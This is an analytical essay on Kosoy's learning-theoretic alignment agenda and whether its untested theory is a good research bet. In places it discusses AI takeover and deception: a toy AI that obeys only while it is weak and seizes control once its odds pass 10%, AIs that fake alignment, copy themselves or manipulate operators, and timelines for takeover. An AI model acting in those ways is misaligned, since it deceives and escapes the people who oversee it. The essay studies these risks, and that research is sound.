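Kosoy worries that a smooth trend may be followed by a phase transition, after which a system behaves completely differently. Engineers may also switch to new algorithms that the old measurements don't cover. She compares AI with climate science, where physicists can explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet and so can defend forecasts for concentrations nobody has observed yet. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever about whether something else was causing the warming. She thinks AI researchers are in that position.

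A trend in test results could mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI gets 1 unit of whatever it values if it obeys, 10 units if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. It obeys as long as its chance of success is below 10%. Researchers who test it when its chances are 1%, 5% and 9% will see perfect obedience each time and will probably expect the same at 20%, when it would in fact try to seize control. Kosoy describes such a case in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023), where AIs go along with people's wishes only as long as people have power over them.

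Someone who understood how this AI makes decisions could predict the change at 10% only if they also knew the payoffs of 1 and 10, which for a trained network would have to be measured. So the example supports doing theory and experiments together more than doing theory first. Kosoy accepts part of this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, writing that a theory can help researchers extrapolate from experiments even if it can't produce numbers by itself.

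An experimenter can object that theories fail outside their range too. A regret bound proved for episodes that always restart gives no guarantee for an agent that runs continuously without restarting. A theorem's assumptions are written down, so people can check whether they still hold in the new conditions. This is an advantage only if the theorem applied to the system in the first place.

Kosoy's own historical comparison is with thermodynamics. Engineers reason better about engines if they know concepts such as heat, work and entropy, even when they calculate nothing. This is a good argument for having a theory, but steam engines came before the theory that explained them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was at work by 1712, and engineers had been improving steam engines for a century when Sadi Carnot published his theory of their limits in 1824. Boilers exploded in the meantime, and engineers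 learned from the explosions. Kosoy's argument holds only if AI is different in that respect, which is the subject of her third premise.

Some experimental alignment researchers share Kosoy's worry about changing conditions. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that measured "agentic misalignment" fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, after changes to the training data, and has stayed there. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand the models' output. Once they can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way. Leike's account supports Kosoy's premise about trends, but it also shows that experimenters nearly eliminated a measured problem without any general theory of agents.

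### How far mathematics can go without data

A physicist who has no data on a phenomenon can't produce the data by thinking. Kosoy says that alignment researchers are in a better position because they study algorithms, which are mathematical objects. Much of the agenda's output is mathematics of this kind. For example, the proof that planning with traps is NP-hard required no observations, and experiments could not have established the result.

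Kosoy also treats theorems as a kind of test. When she announced her thesis on bandits, she wrote that it was "solidifying our confidence" in infra-Bayesianism as a viable approach. That is reasonable, because it would have counted heavily against the framework if agents with credal sets had been unable to learn even in simple bandits. She told Petillo that Gergely Szűcs's work on quantum mechanics was also a kind of test case, since it applies infra-Bayesian physicalism to an old philosophical confusion. Such tests can show that a framework is coherent and fruitful, but not that it suits the problems real agents face.

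Kosoy then told Petillo that the theory needs both mathematics and assumptions about the real world's properties, and conceded that choosing those assumptions requires empirical input. A learning theorem has the form "if the world has property P, this algorithm loses at most a certain amount of reward". Even after mathematicians prove such a theorem, only observation can show that the world has property P.

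The details of P can make a large difference. In Kosoy's bound for bandits, the angle parameter *S* depends on the equations that describe the problem, and if *S* is 0.01 instead of 1, the agent needs 10,000 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Finding the equations that describe a real problem, such as a city's traffic, requires observing it.

Her reply is that people already know a great deal about the world. Given existing physics and other sciences, she finds it plausible that mathematicians could answer all the remaining questions without further data, though she would still use data to speed things up. But knowing the underlying laws often isn't enough. Scientists knew the physics that governs how proteins fold long before anyone could reliably predict a protein's shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold did so in 2020, after training on more than 100,000 structures measured by biologists.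 Scientists had lacked a usable description of the regularities in protein shapes, and a frugal universal prior is supposed to describe such regularities for the world in general.

Kosoy's best clue about the prior also came from experiments, through the practical success of deep learning. Because deep learning works on text, sound and images alike, she infers that whatever makes the world learnable is a simple, general property. She suspects that it has to do with things being made of parts, and with processes that run at separate scales of space and time.

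In 2018 she expected that some quantities in a final safety analysis would be very hard to derive from first principles, because they involve people and the physical universe. The ways she listed to estimate them included studying the human brain and running experiments with weak AI systems that interact with people.

A trained network is a mathematical object, and engineers know every number in it, but they still can't deduce what it will do. They have to run it and watch, which amounts to an experiment. The second premise holds for theorems about what any agent could learn, but it is much weaker for choosing assumptions and studying particular networks, both of which the agenda eventually needs. Theorists can make a lot of progress without data, but that progress may rest on the wrong assumptions.

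### A failure nobody can repeat

Kosoy expects AI companies to find workable patches for faults such as jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because they can keep trying until something works. They couldn't keep trying after an AI had killed everyone. She also told Petillo that the most obvious kinds of evidence, such as an AI copying itself onto other computers or manipulating its operators, would probably appear only when it was almost too late to act.

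Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI with human feedback, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in response to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argues that they can still learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that. Aircraft designers, for example, want a new airliner's first flight with passengers to succeed, and they prepare for it with wind tunnels and test flights.

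Kosoy mostly criticized Christiano's positions in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), though she admitted significant uncertainty on many points. She argues most clearly against relying on early tests in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. An AI might pretend to be aligned to get what it wants. Or it might behave well for reasons very different from the ones its designers imagine, and then behave badly in a new situation. Tools that read a model's motives from its internal workings would help, but she asks how anyone would know they work without a theory or some other reliable way to measure alignment.

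The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose researchers have five tests, each of which misses one dangerous system in five. If the misses are independent, only about one dangerous system in 3,000 passes all five. If the tests all miss the same systems, for instance because a system that recognises one test recognises them all, one in five passes. Researchers may not be able to tell these cases apart from the test results alone, because nobody knows which of the systems that passed are dangerous.

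One partial way around this is to train a model to have a hidden goal and ask a team that doesn't know the goal to find it. Researchers then have to assume that methods that find planted goals also find goals that arise by accident, which is the problem of extrapolation again. So the third premise gives little support to theory by itself. It makes mistakes more serious, but early experiments are uninformative only if their results fail to carry over.

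Kosoy doesn't seem to hold the stronger claim that Christiano rejects, because her plan includes low-risk tests before any ambitious ones. The danger of a failure that allows no second attempt is a reason to want very high confidence before deploying a powerful AI, but not a reason to postpone an experiment with a two-armed bandit.

### Where the next researcher should go

Kosoy wants theorists and experimenters to work in a loop, with experiments producing phenomena to explain and theorists suggesting which experiments would be most interesting. But she told Petillo that experimenters need a theory to connect their work to, and that because theory had fallen behind, the field most urgently needed more theorists.

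The imbalance she described was large. In 2025, the agenda had an estimated three full-time staff, while more than 500 people, most of them at the big AI companies, worked on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. But a neglected field isn't always the best place for another researcher. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that hers has many problems that people could start on in parallel, and she sets out at least seventeen numbered directions for research. That answers Soares if the directions are separate, but several of them depend on a frugal prior or a better measure of complexity, so progress may be less parallel than the list suggests.

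Alignment as a whole may have too many experimenters for each theorist, but the learning-theoretic agenda had a few theorists and no experimenters. If neglect is a reason to add someone, the agenda should arguably have next hired someone who could test its existing algorithms. Kosoy could answer that experiments would be premature, but that would be an argument about the state of the theory rather than about neglect.

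Funding for theory has grown since the interview. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that its alignment fund and partners have £27 million available. The first round received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions, and the 60 funded projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. Researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory, are also starting a large nonprofit called Resolution. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they doubt that the experimental programmes at AI companies will give anyone enough confidence before a superintelligence is trained.

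Resolution's founders nevertheless plan to invest in both theory and experiments, and to automate much of the work. Automation changes the fourth premise more than the extra money does. AI systems proved or refuted several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, so proofs may soon be much easier to get than they were when Kosoy gave the interview. The agenda could benefit a great deal, since it has many open problems and few people working on them. But somebody would still have to decide which definitions are worth proving theorems about, and evidence from real systems is one of the few things that could guide that choice.

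### Testing the comparison with cryptography

Kosoy wants proofs of alignment to resemble proofs in cryptography, and a simple cipher shows what that would involve. In the one-time pad, the message *m* and the key *k* are strings of bits of the same length. The sender transmits

$$c = m \oplus k,$$

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. If all keys are equally likely, any message of that length could have produced *c*, each with the same probability. Therefore

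$$P(m \mid c) = P(m),$$

and an eavesdropper who sees *c* learns nothing about the message except its length.

The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. If the sender uses it for two messages, the key cancels out when the two ciphertexts are combined, giving $c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$, and a skilled codebreaker can often recover both messages. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The theorem was still true, and its assumptions had already shown which mistakes to look for.

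An alignment theorem could be useful in the same way. Kosoy says that people would have to check meticulously whether its assumptions hold in the actual system, perhaps with help from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The comparison is most persuasive here, because experimenters would know which assumptions to test. They would still have plenty of work to do, so theory alone could never be enough.

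Cryptographers rely on something close to experiment. Most ciphers in use are secure only if some unproved conjecture is true, and the main evidence for such a conjecture is that many capable people have tried to break the cipher and failed. AES, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has no proof of security from a simpler assumption, and people trust it because decades of attacks have failed. SIKE, a newer scheme based on elegant mathematics, had reached the fourth round of an American government selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, using about an hour of computation on one processor core. Very few people have tried to break the agenda's conjectures, and one of Kosoy's, about recovering an agent's utility function, has already turned out to be false as stated.

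In 2018 Kosoy asked that every mathematical assumption behind an aligned AI be proved, or supported by evidence comparable to that for the leading conjectures of complexity theory. Even that standard offers no certainty, since the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of those conjectures until it was refuted in October 2026. When an assumption fails in cryptography, engineers can usually replace the cipher, although old secrets may be exposed. If Kosoy is right that the worst AI failure allows no second attempt, alignment needs firmer assumptions than cryptography has.

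Cryptographers can also state their goal more precisely than alignment researchers can. They can call an encryption scheme secure if an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one can't guess which it was noticeably more than half the time. Alignment has no agreed definition like that, and much of the agenda is an attempt to find one. If the definition misdescribes what people value, a proof that an AI meets it offers no protection, and checking the code won't reveal the error.

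Finally, programmers write a cipher's code to match a specification, but nobody writes a neural network's weights that way. A proof about an idealised agent would therefore apply to a network only if someone could show that the network resembles that agent closely enough.

### Three routes from theory to use

Kosoy described three ways to close this gap, and each makes experiments worthwhile at a different stage.

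The approach closest to cryptography is to build new algorithms, outside deep learning, that people understand mathematically from the start. In CORAL's funding appeal, Kosoy suggests that compositional learning theory might lead to algorithms with strong guarantees that could compete with deep learning. Engineers would first need a prior that describes a world by its parts, and a planning method fast enough to run. They could begin testing as soon as one such algorithm handled a problem of moderate size, long before it was competitive. Competing would be very hard because deep learning has had years of heavy investment.

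Alternatively, theorists could combine the agenda with a future theory of deep learning. Kosoy thinks that strong conjectures about how deep learning works might be enough, without a fully proved theory. These conjectures would have to describe the hypotheses that networks learn in terms that a theory of agents could use. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, covers a related question: how training and a learner's built-in preferences among hypotheses affect behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Researchers can test each conjecture on small networks as it appears, without waiting for a finished theory. The searches for belief states inside transformers are already experiments of this type.

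The remaining route is to reason by analogy. Engineers would take a simple algorithm with a proof that it is aligned, and design a more powerful one that resembles it but has no proof. Kosoy's precedent is Q-learning, a method from the 1980s that keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting well. After the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it updates the entry:

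$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here α is the step size and γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that in a finite Markov decision process the table converges to the correct values, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

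A video game has too many possible screens for a table to hold an entry for each, so in 2013 DeepMind replaced Q-learning's table with a neural network. This "deep Q-learning" learned to play Atari games from the pixels. The table version was a good guide to the design, even though its convergence proof no longer applied.

A standard example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that all rewards are zero, so the correct value of every state is zero. There is one action, and it leads from state 1 to state 2. Instead of a table, the agent stores one number *w*, and estimates the states' values as *w* and 2*w*. If it updates only on moves out of state 1, the rule becomes

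$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,].$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. After 100 updates, the estimate is about 2,200 times its starting value, although the right answer is zero. This couldn't happen with a table, because changing the entry for state 1 wouldn't change the entry for state 2. DeepMind's engineers made their version more stable by replaying old experiences in random order and calculating the targets with an older copy of the network. They had to run the program to find out how well these measures worked.

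Losing the proof was acceptable for game-playing, but for alignment the proof was the reason for wanting the theory. On this route, experiments would therefore have to provide most of the assurance, and they would need to begin early. The aligned toy algorithm Kosoy has in mind doesn't exist yet, but infra-Bayesian bandit algorithms with regret bounds do. Researchers could already replace the lists of hypotheses in these algorithms with a neural network and measure how much of the worst-case guarantee still holds.

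### An order of work without dates

Kosoy has said what should come before experiments, but not when they should start. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* sets out the order she prefers:

1. Stop other work on making AI more capable, as far as possible.
2. Develop the theory of agents until it supports adequate alignment protocols with high confidence, and leave the results that would make AI more powerful until as late as possible.
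3. Test the theory in ways that carry minimal risk even if it is wrong.
4. Return to the theory if the tests reveal problems.
5. Run more ambitious tests, step by step, until it is safe to deploy an AI that can defend people against dangerous ones.

At the end of 2023 she thought there was "a long way to go" with the theory. She was prepared to wait partly because she expected dangerous AI to be decades away.

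Another reason to do theory first is that if a company discovers a more powerful kind of AI by trial and error, the knowledge may spread to careless developers before anyone has learned to control it. Kosoy compares this with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Theoretical discoveries can leak too, but she argues that this is a problem only in some cases, and that a careless developer would usually still have to turn the theory into a working system. The argument gives some reason to avoid experiments that advance the most powerful models, but no reason to avoid simulating a known bandit algorithm on a laptop.

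The theoretical stage might also never end, because intelligence may have no simple theory. Kosoy argued against this in 2018, again citing humans' success at things that evolution never selected them for. That success would be an astonishing coincidence, she argued, if the brain were a collection of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem. If a simple general algorithm exists, evolution could plausibly have found it. One reader suggested that intelligence might instead consist of many separate innovations, each useful across a fairly broad range of tasks. This would also explain the success, but theorists would have a long catalogue instead of a compact theory. Kosoy thought that the number of innovations that matter in principle would still be small. To those who doubt that her theory is possible at all, she replies in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that a competent civilisation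 would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else.

Since then, speaking for CORAL, she has described the place of experiments in more detail. Someone feared that she and Appel might one day build a superintelligence based on computational superimitation. She replied that she did hope to build one, but only under several conditions. The theory would have to be far more developed, and its assumptions simpler and better connected with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Researchers would also have to validate the assumptions by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools derived from the theory. She would then keep waiting for stronger validation unless another project was about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

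This plan requires experiments, which many critics of the agenda would not expect. But the scaled-down models come at a late stage, and no milestone marks when that stage begins. The interpretability tools also have to come from the theory, so anyone who followed the plan literally could keep postponing the tests for as long as the theory remained unfinished.

### The experimental group that didn't start

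In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy gave a different explanation for the delay. She said that there were already questions on which she would like to see experiments, though she didn't name them. Her long-term plans included an experimental group that would work closely with her, but she hadn't got around to setting it up.

If some questions were ready for experiments around the end of 2023, the principle that theory should come first can't explain why nobody was running them. The reason was that a very small team had chosen to spend its time on theory. The team could have chosen differently, but its choice is understandable. Two people did most of the work, so moving one of them to experiments would have halved the theoretical output, and Kosoy believed that theory was the bottleneck.

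There is no sign that the group exists as of early December 2026. According to the posts listed on Kosoy's forum profile, in 2022 she advertised for a mathematician and for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, and announced a prize for work on the agenda. In 2023 she offered a training track in agent foundations, and in February 2025 she asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme. She did not advertise for an experimenter in any of these posts. Her research announcements in 2025 were for two theoretical papers, and her October 2026 paper with Pathak is also theoretical.

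The three research areas in CORAL's appeal for a third researcher are all theoretical, and the new person would help write papers in them. Kosoy lists three ways the project could fail: CORAL might not find anyone suitable, the person might lack the skills, or the chosen research direction might be largely unsuccessful. She doesn't propose an experiment that could help detect an unsuccessful direction early.

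The existing experiments came from outside CORAL. Aryal and colleagues built their agent without waiting for a finished theory or for Kosoy's experimental group.

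## Whether the lack of tests counts against the agenda as a research bet

Someone who complains that nobody has tested the agenda may mean that it is probably wrong, or that it is a poor use of scarce researchers even if it is right. These complaints need separate answers, because a sound theory can be finished too late to matter, and a theory with a small chance of being right can still be worth pursuing if it needs few researchers.

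### What can go wrong without outside checks

Critics of untested theory worry mostly that its theorems will be correct but about the wrong thing. Other mathematicians usually catch a mistake in a proof, but they may never catch this kind of error, because every step is valid. Without results from real systems that could count against a definition, theorists tend to keep the one that gives the neatest theorems and then build on it for years.

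In the toy bandits, for example, an agent that always pulled the arm with the better guarantee had no regret by the infra-Bayesian standard, even if the other arm kept giving higher rewards. Anyone could work this out on paper, but someone who watches the agent ignore the more rewarding arm for a thousand rounds is more likely to question the standard.

A commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* suspects alignment researchers of "mathophilia or maybe physics envy". The commenter doubts that mathematics can lead all the way from atoms to human values in a form engineers could implement. They expect more from machine learning and psychology, which use mathematics but rarely rely on provable formulations of their problems.

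Stuart Armstrong is a more interesting critic because he had spent years on theory before moving on to experiments with image classifiers. The classifiers were trained on pictures of faces with words written on them, in which the expression always matched the word, and later had to detect that either feature could explain the labels. Soares's 2022 review of alignment proposals quotes Armstrong's conclusion that the key insights "do not lie in high-level philosophy, mathematics, or modelling". Armstrong expected practical experiments to produce the theoretical insights. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that making a classifier more careful may have as little to do with making a superhuman AI safe as building a safe bridge has to do with building a safe elevator. That is a fair objection to replacing theory with work on classifiers, but it doesn't apply to experiments on infra-Bayesian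 agents, which would test the objects the theory is about.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had the narrower complaint that theorists were reluctant to make assumptions about the real world. Any explanation of why neural networks generalise needs such an assumption, because a network that generalises well on pictures of handwritten digits can also memorise the same pictures with random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied in a forum exchange that infra-Bayesianism does assume something about the world, namely that some partial model of it is both true and good enough to earn a decent reward. That would be false if nobody could predict anything without tracking every particle. Shah found the assumption reasonable and agreed that infra-Bayesianism was plausibly on a path to helping eventually, though the work so far didn't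 seem to him to be making much progress.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy recommends judging a theory by starting from plausible assumptions, building on them, and seeing whether the result is rich, fits with other knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice. The agenda does fairly well on the criteria that need no experiment. Appel's work on regret bounds turned out to be closely linked to Garrabrant induction, a separate theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Kosoy has conjectured that a set of axioms might single out the maximin rule, which would help answer the objection that focusing on the worst case is arbitrary. Kosoy and Appel found the monotonicity problem in infra-Bayesian physicalism by working out what their theory implied.

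Another check that needs no experiment is to ask what the new theory guarantees that older learning theory didn't. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written by a trainee in the MATS research programme, makes this comparison for general environments.

These checks are good at exposing incoherence but can easily miss irrelevance. For instance, the link with Garrabrant induction connects two theories developed in the same small community, and neither has been tested or used much in real systems. Kosoy's own list includes practical usefulness, where the agenda has the least to show.

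Scott Aaronson has suggested a lower bar, that a field needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, and the agenda meets it by having the theory. Commenters on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligence, disagreed about how often theory alone has been enough in the past. One claimed that since the eighteenth century nearly every science has begun with trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with the abstract theory usually coming much later. Another offered general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein started in 1907 from the principle that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and published his field equations in 1915. Physicists didn't detect the gravitational waves he predicted until a century later.

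But Einstein always had an easy way to check his theory against observation. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, a discrepancy later put at 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of general relativity gave only 18, while the final version gave 43. So the favourite example of pure theory failed one test and passed another within eight years, which is how long the learning-theoretic agenda has been running.

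### How far the missing tests should lower an estimate

Critics are right that missing tests should lower one's confidence, but the size of the effect depends on what one expected. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance of being useful for alignment before considering its record. Let *a* be the probability that eight years pass without a convincing test if the theory is useful, and let the same probability be 0.95 if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

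$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{no test}) = \frac{0.2\,a}{0.2\,a + 0.8 \times 0.95}.$$

The inputs are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. The last column expresses *a* as a constant yearly chance that a useful theory produces a convincing test.

| Chance of no test if the theory is useful | Estimate afterwards | Yearly chance of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 6% |
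| 0.4 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 18% |

Someone who thinks useful theories of this kind are slow to reach experiments should barely change their estimate. Someone who expected a test within a decade or so should roughly halve theirs. With the same yearly chances, another eight years without a test would widen the gap, leaving the first person at 15% and the second at 4%.

Information theory, which Kosoy has used as an example of what she hopes to create, gives some support to both. Claude Shannon published his limits on reliable communication in 1948, and engineers didn't come close to them until 45 years later, with the turbo codes of 1993. But Richard Hamming had published practical error-correcting codes by 1950, two years after Shannon's paper.

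If nobody tries to test a theory, the lack of results is little evidence of whether it would have passed. CORAL had no experimenters, and if that would have been equally likely whether the theory was useful or not, the estimate should stay at 20%. A sceptic can answer that people outside CORAL were free to test infra-Bayesianism from 2020 onwards, and that their lack of interest is evidence against it. That evidence is very weak, because the mathematics is hard to learn. One forum critic of computational superimitation, the agenda's alignment proposal, complained that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them. This difficulty helps excuse the missing tests, but it also makes errors about the theory's relevance more likely to go unnoticed.

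Secrecy could also explain some of the missing tests. In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter described how engineers might bring something like infra-Bayesianism into the training of language models. Kosoy declined to speculate in public about such rough implementations because she thought the ideas might be dangerous to spread. So even if the theory is useful, researchers could have kept their results private or chosen not to run tests, and outsiders would see no experiments in either case. This raises *a* somewhat for experiments on powerful models, but hardly at all for a bandit experiment on a laptop.

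The toy results of May 2026 change the estimate very little. Much of that work checked that a program did what its equations required, and a useless theory can pass such a check almost as easily as a useful one. If a useful theory has a 0.9 chance of passing and a useless one has a 0.85 chance, a pass raises a 17% estimate to 18%.

A value of *a* between 0.6 and 0.8 seems about right for a theory that has two or three people working on it, none of them assigned to experiments. At that value, the missing tests are a mild reason to doubt the agenda. They would be a much stronger reason if it had employed thirty people for the same eight years.

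### Right, in time and adopted

For the agenda to reduce the danger from AI, the theory has to be right, somebody has to finish it in time, and the people who build AI have to use it. Its value is therefore roughly proportional to

$$P(\text{right}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{right}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{right and in time}).$$

With 17% for the first factor, 20% for the second and 30% for the third, the product is about 1%.

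Kosoy counts a theory as "finished" once it exists and people can use it for its intended purpose. She explained this to a commenter who doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents, and gave information theory as an example. She also counted complexity theory, although many of its main conjectures were unproved.

Even so, a lot of work would remain between such a theory and a working system. In Kosoy's 2023 plan, the alignment proposal, then an informal model, would first become a toy model with rigorous proofs but completely unrealistic assumptions. It would then become a model realistic enough that people could conceivably build it in some utopian scenario, such as one in which all other capability research had stopped and they had 100 years. The assumptions would have to become more realistic still before anyone built the real system. Kosoy thought at the time that progress had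 been good for the hours invested and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but that most of the work lay ahead.

Adoption may be just as hard. The commenter in the 2025 discussion predicted that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would be a change to how engineers train them as agents, designed to make them generalise more cautiously. The commenter expected few of the theorems to carry over, leaving only a general pessimism about uncertain situations. Kosoy answered that she doesn't usually consider safer language-model agents a viable route to aligned AI, and that the theory has to come before anyone can say with confidence which approaches are promising. If she is right about such agents, the companies would have to give up much of their current technology, or somebody would have to stop them from using it.

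A commenter on *PSA* thinks theoretical alignment is in a slump for a related reason. Many theorists had assumed that building a general intelligence would require understanding intelligence, and that this understanding would also help people steer it. Engineers then got most of the way to general intelligence with computing power, data and trial and error, which made it hard to see where the theory fits. Another commenter objected that the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, also does theory, but designs its methods to be applied to language models. So theorists can work on foundations and still develop methods that others could adopt. Demski has suggested that something similar might be possible for this agenda, using networks close to today's that plan with an explicit model of the world, but he called the idea very speculative.

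The product also leaves out possible harm. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* warns that most research on pointing AIs in a chosen direction probably also helps make them more capable, and that the capability gains would come far sooner than a solution to alignment. This applies to the frugal universal prior, which would be very useful to anyone trying to build a powerful agent, aligned or not. Kosoy wants to leave such results until as late as possible, but the prior is close to the centre of the agenda, which limits how long it can be delayed.

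### How much time there is

At the end of 2023, Kosoy told Petillo that forecasts of human-level AI within ten years were "a little extreme", and that she expected "multiple decades" before AI that threatens human existence. In the 2025 forum discussion, she said that more than 15 years more likely than not remained, and that two years would probably be too short for any method to make a real difference. She doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate.

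Others have moved towards much earlier dates. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises the estimated chance that AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Christiano went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

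Suppose the theory needs 15 more years, and that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving in each of them.

| Yearly chance that dangerous AI arrives | Chance that it arrives within 3 years | Chance that 15 years pass first |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 13% | 50% |
| 10% | 27% | 21% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.5% |

The top row is close to Kosoy's view in 2025, and the bottom row is one way to quantify Christiano's warning, which included no number. Moving from the top row to the bottom cuts the value of the agenda by a factor of about a hundred, while the argument over missing tests changed it by less than a factor of two. So people who disagree about whether the agenda is a good bet probably disagree mostly about timelines, even when they talk about experiments.

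MIRI spent most of its existence looking for a mathematical theory of alignment, and it supported Kosoy's work. But its leaders came to believe that timelines were too short to develop the theory, so they turned to outreach and policy. *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter from MIRI, promotes a short film about superintelligence and welcomes a statement by Anthropic that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.

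Kosoy didn't join in this turn. She told Petillo that successful regulation would only give people more time, and asked what they would use it for. She still thinks foundational theory is the most important answer, and her own skills are also in mathematics. She isn't against regulation, and CORAL has said it will vocally support a global moratorium on AI that would apply to CORAL as well.

Her reply is better than it may look to someone with short timelines. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments impose a long pause, theorists would finish in half of those cases, and the bottom row is right otherwise. The chance of finishing in time is then about 5%, ten times what it would be with no chance of a pause. For people who share Christiano's fears, almost all of the agenda's value comes from the cases in which MIRI's policy work succeeds.

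### Whether more people would shorten the wait

Nate Soares expects AI systems at some point to generalise their abilities far beyond their training while their alignment fails to keep up, and he thinks most alignment research doesn't address this. He counts Kosoy among the few whose work does, and says that success would bring a better understanding of how to aim minds in general. But he estimated in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, research of this kind would take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them.

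He allowed that early breakthroughs might lead to others, or that fifty people might find something that three to six had missed. This is less likely if, as he claimed, alignment researchers don't stack. He argued that people with the vision to lead research tend to pursue their own directions, and that helpers might double a leader's speed but not multiply it by ten. He mentioned Appel's work with Kosoy as a case where a second person does seem to help. *A note about differential technological development* also compares alignment with general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which seem to have needed a long sequence of steps, each depending on the last.

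The disagreement comes down to how much of the work is serial. If a share *s* of a century's work must happen in sequence, and *k* times as many people divide the rest perfectly, the time needed in years is

$$100\left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right).$$

With ten times as many people, the century of work would take 10 years if none of it is serial, 28 years if a fifth is, and 55 years if half is.

Kosoy replied to Soares that her agenda has plenty of problems that people can start on separately, and there is some evidence for this. Hanna Gabor, one of her trainees, developed "infra-Bayesian haggling", which addresses how several agents settle on an outcome. Kosoy came to consider it the most promising direction for that part of the theory. Another trainee, Ali Cataltepe, found a way to account for running time in string machines. In late 2024 Kosoy still thought that the shortage of competent researchers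 was the bottleneck, and in January 2026 she was again advertising for people to mentor.

These trainees added to the programme in directions Kosoy had laid out. But in late 2024 Kosoy described the frugal prior, which several of the other problems depend on, as "still very much open". More people would therefore be useful, but they probably couldn't finish the theory in three years.

### What AI mathematicians could change

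AI could also shorten the serial part of the work, where each step depends on the last. If a proof takes an afternoon instead of six months, even a long sequence of them goes quickly. AI systems settled famous conjectures in 2026, so this is no longer speculation.

The time saved depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. If proofs make up 70% of Soares's century and come to take no time, 30 years of work remain, or five years if they make up 95%. Proofs would have to make up 97% of the work for the rest to fit into three years.

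The lack of tests probably doesn't count against the agenda as a research bet. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In most of mathematics, a proof settles the question even if it brings little understanding, but many questions in a theory of agents aren't yet precise enough to settle.

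A good example is a problem that UK AISI's research agenda takes from Kosoy, which is to find something close to a frugal universal prior, or a language of hypotheses that would define one, so that alignment proofs apply to agents able to run on the largest computers. An AI could propose such a language and prove that planning in it is fast, and a proof checker could confirm the result. But the language must also be rich enough to describe the real world, and nobody has stated that requirement formally. An AI given only the formal part could return something like decision processes with a handful of states, which are easy to plan for but nearly useless.

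Finding out whether a proposed language fits real data would require an experiment, and experiments become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. When a proof takes a year, theorists can choose their definitions by taste, because they will only ever explore a few. If machines can develop a hundred mathematically correct candidate theories in a month, theorists need some way to reject ninety-nine of them.

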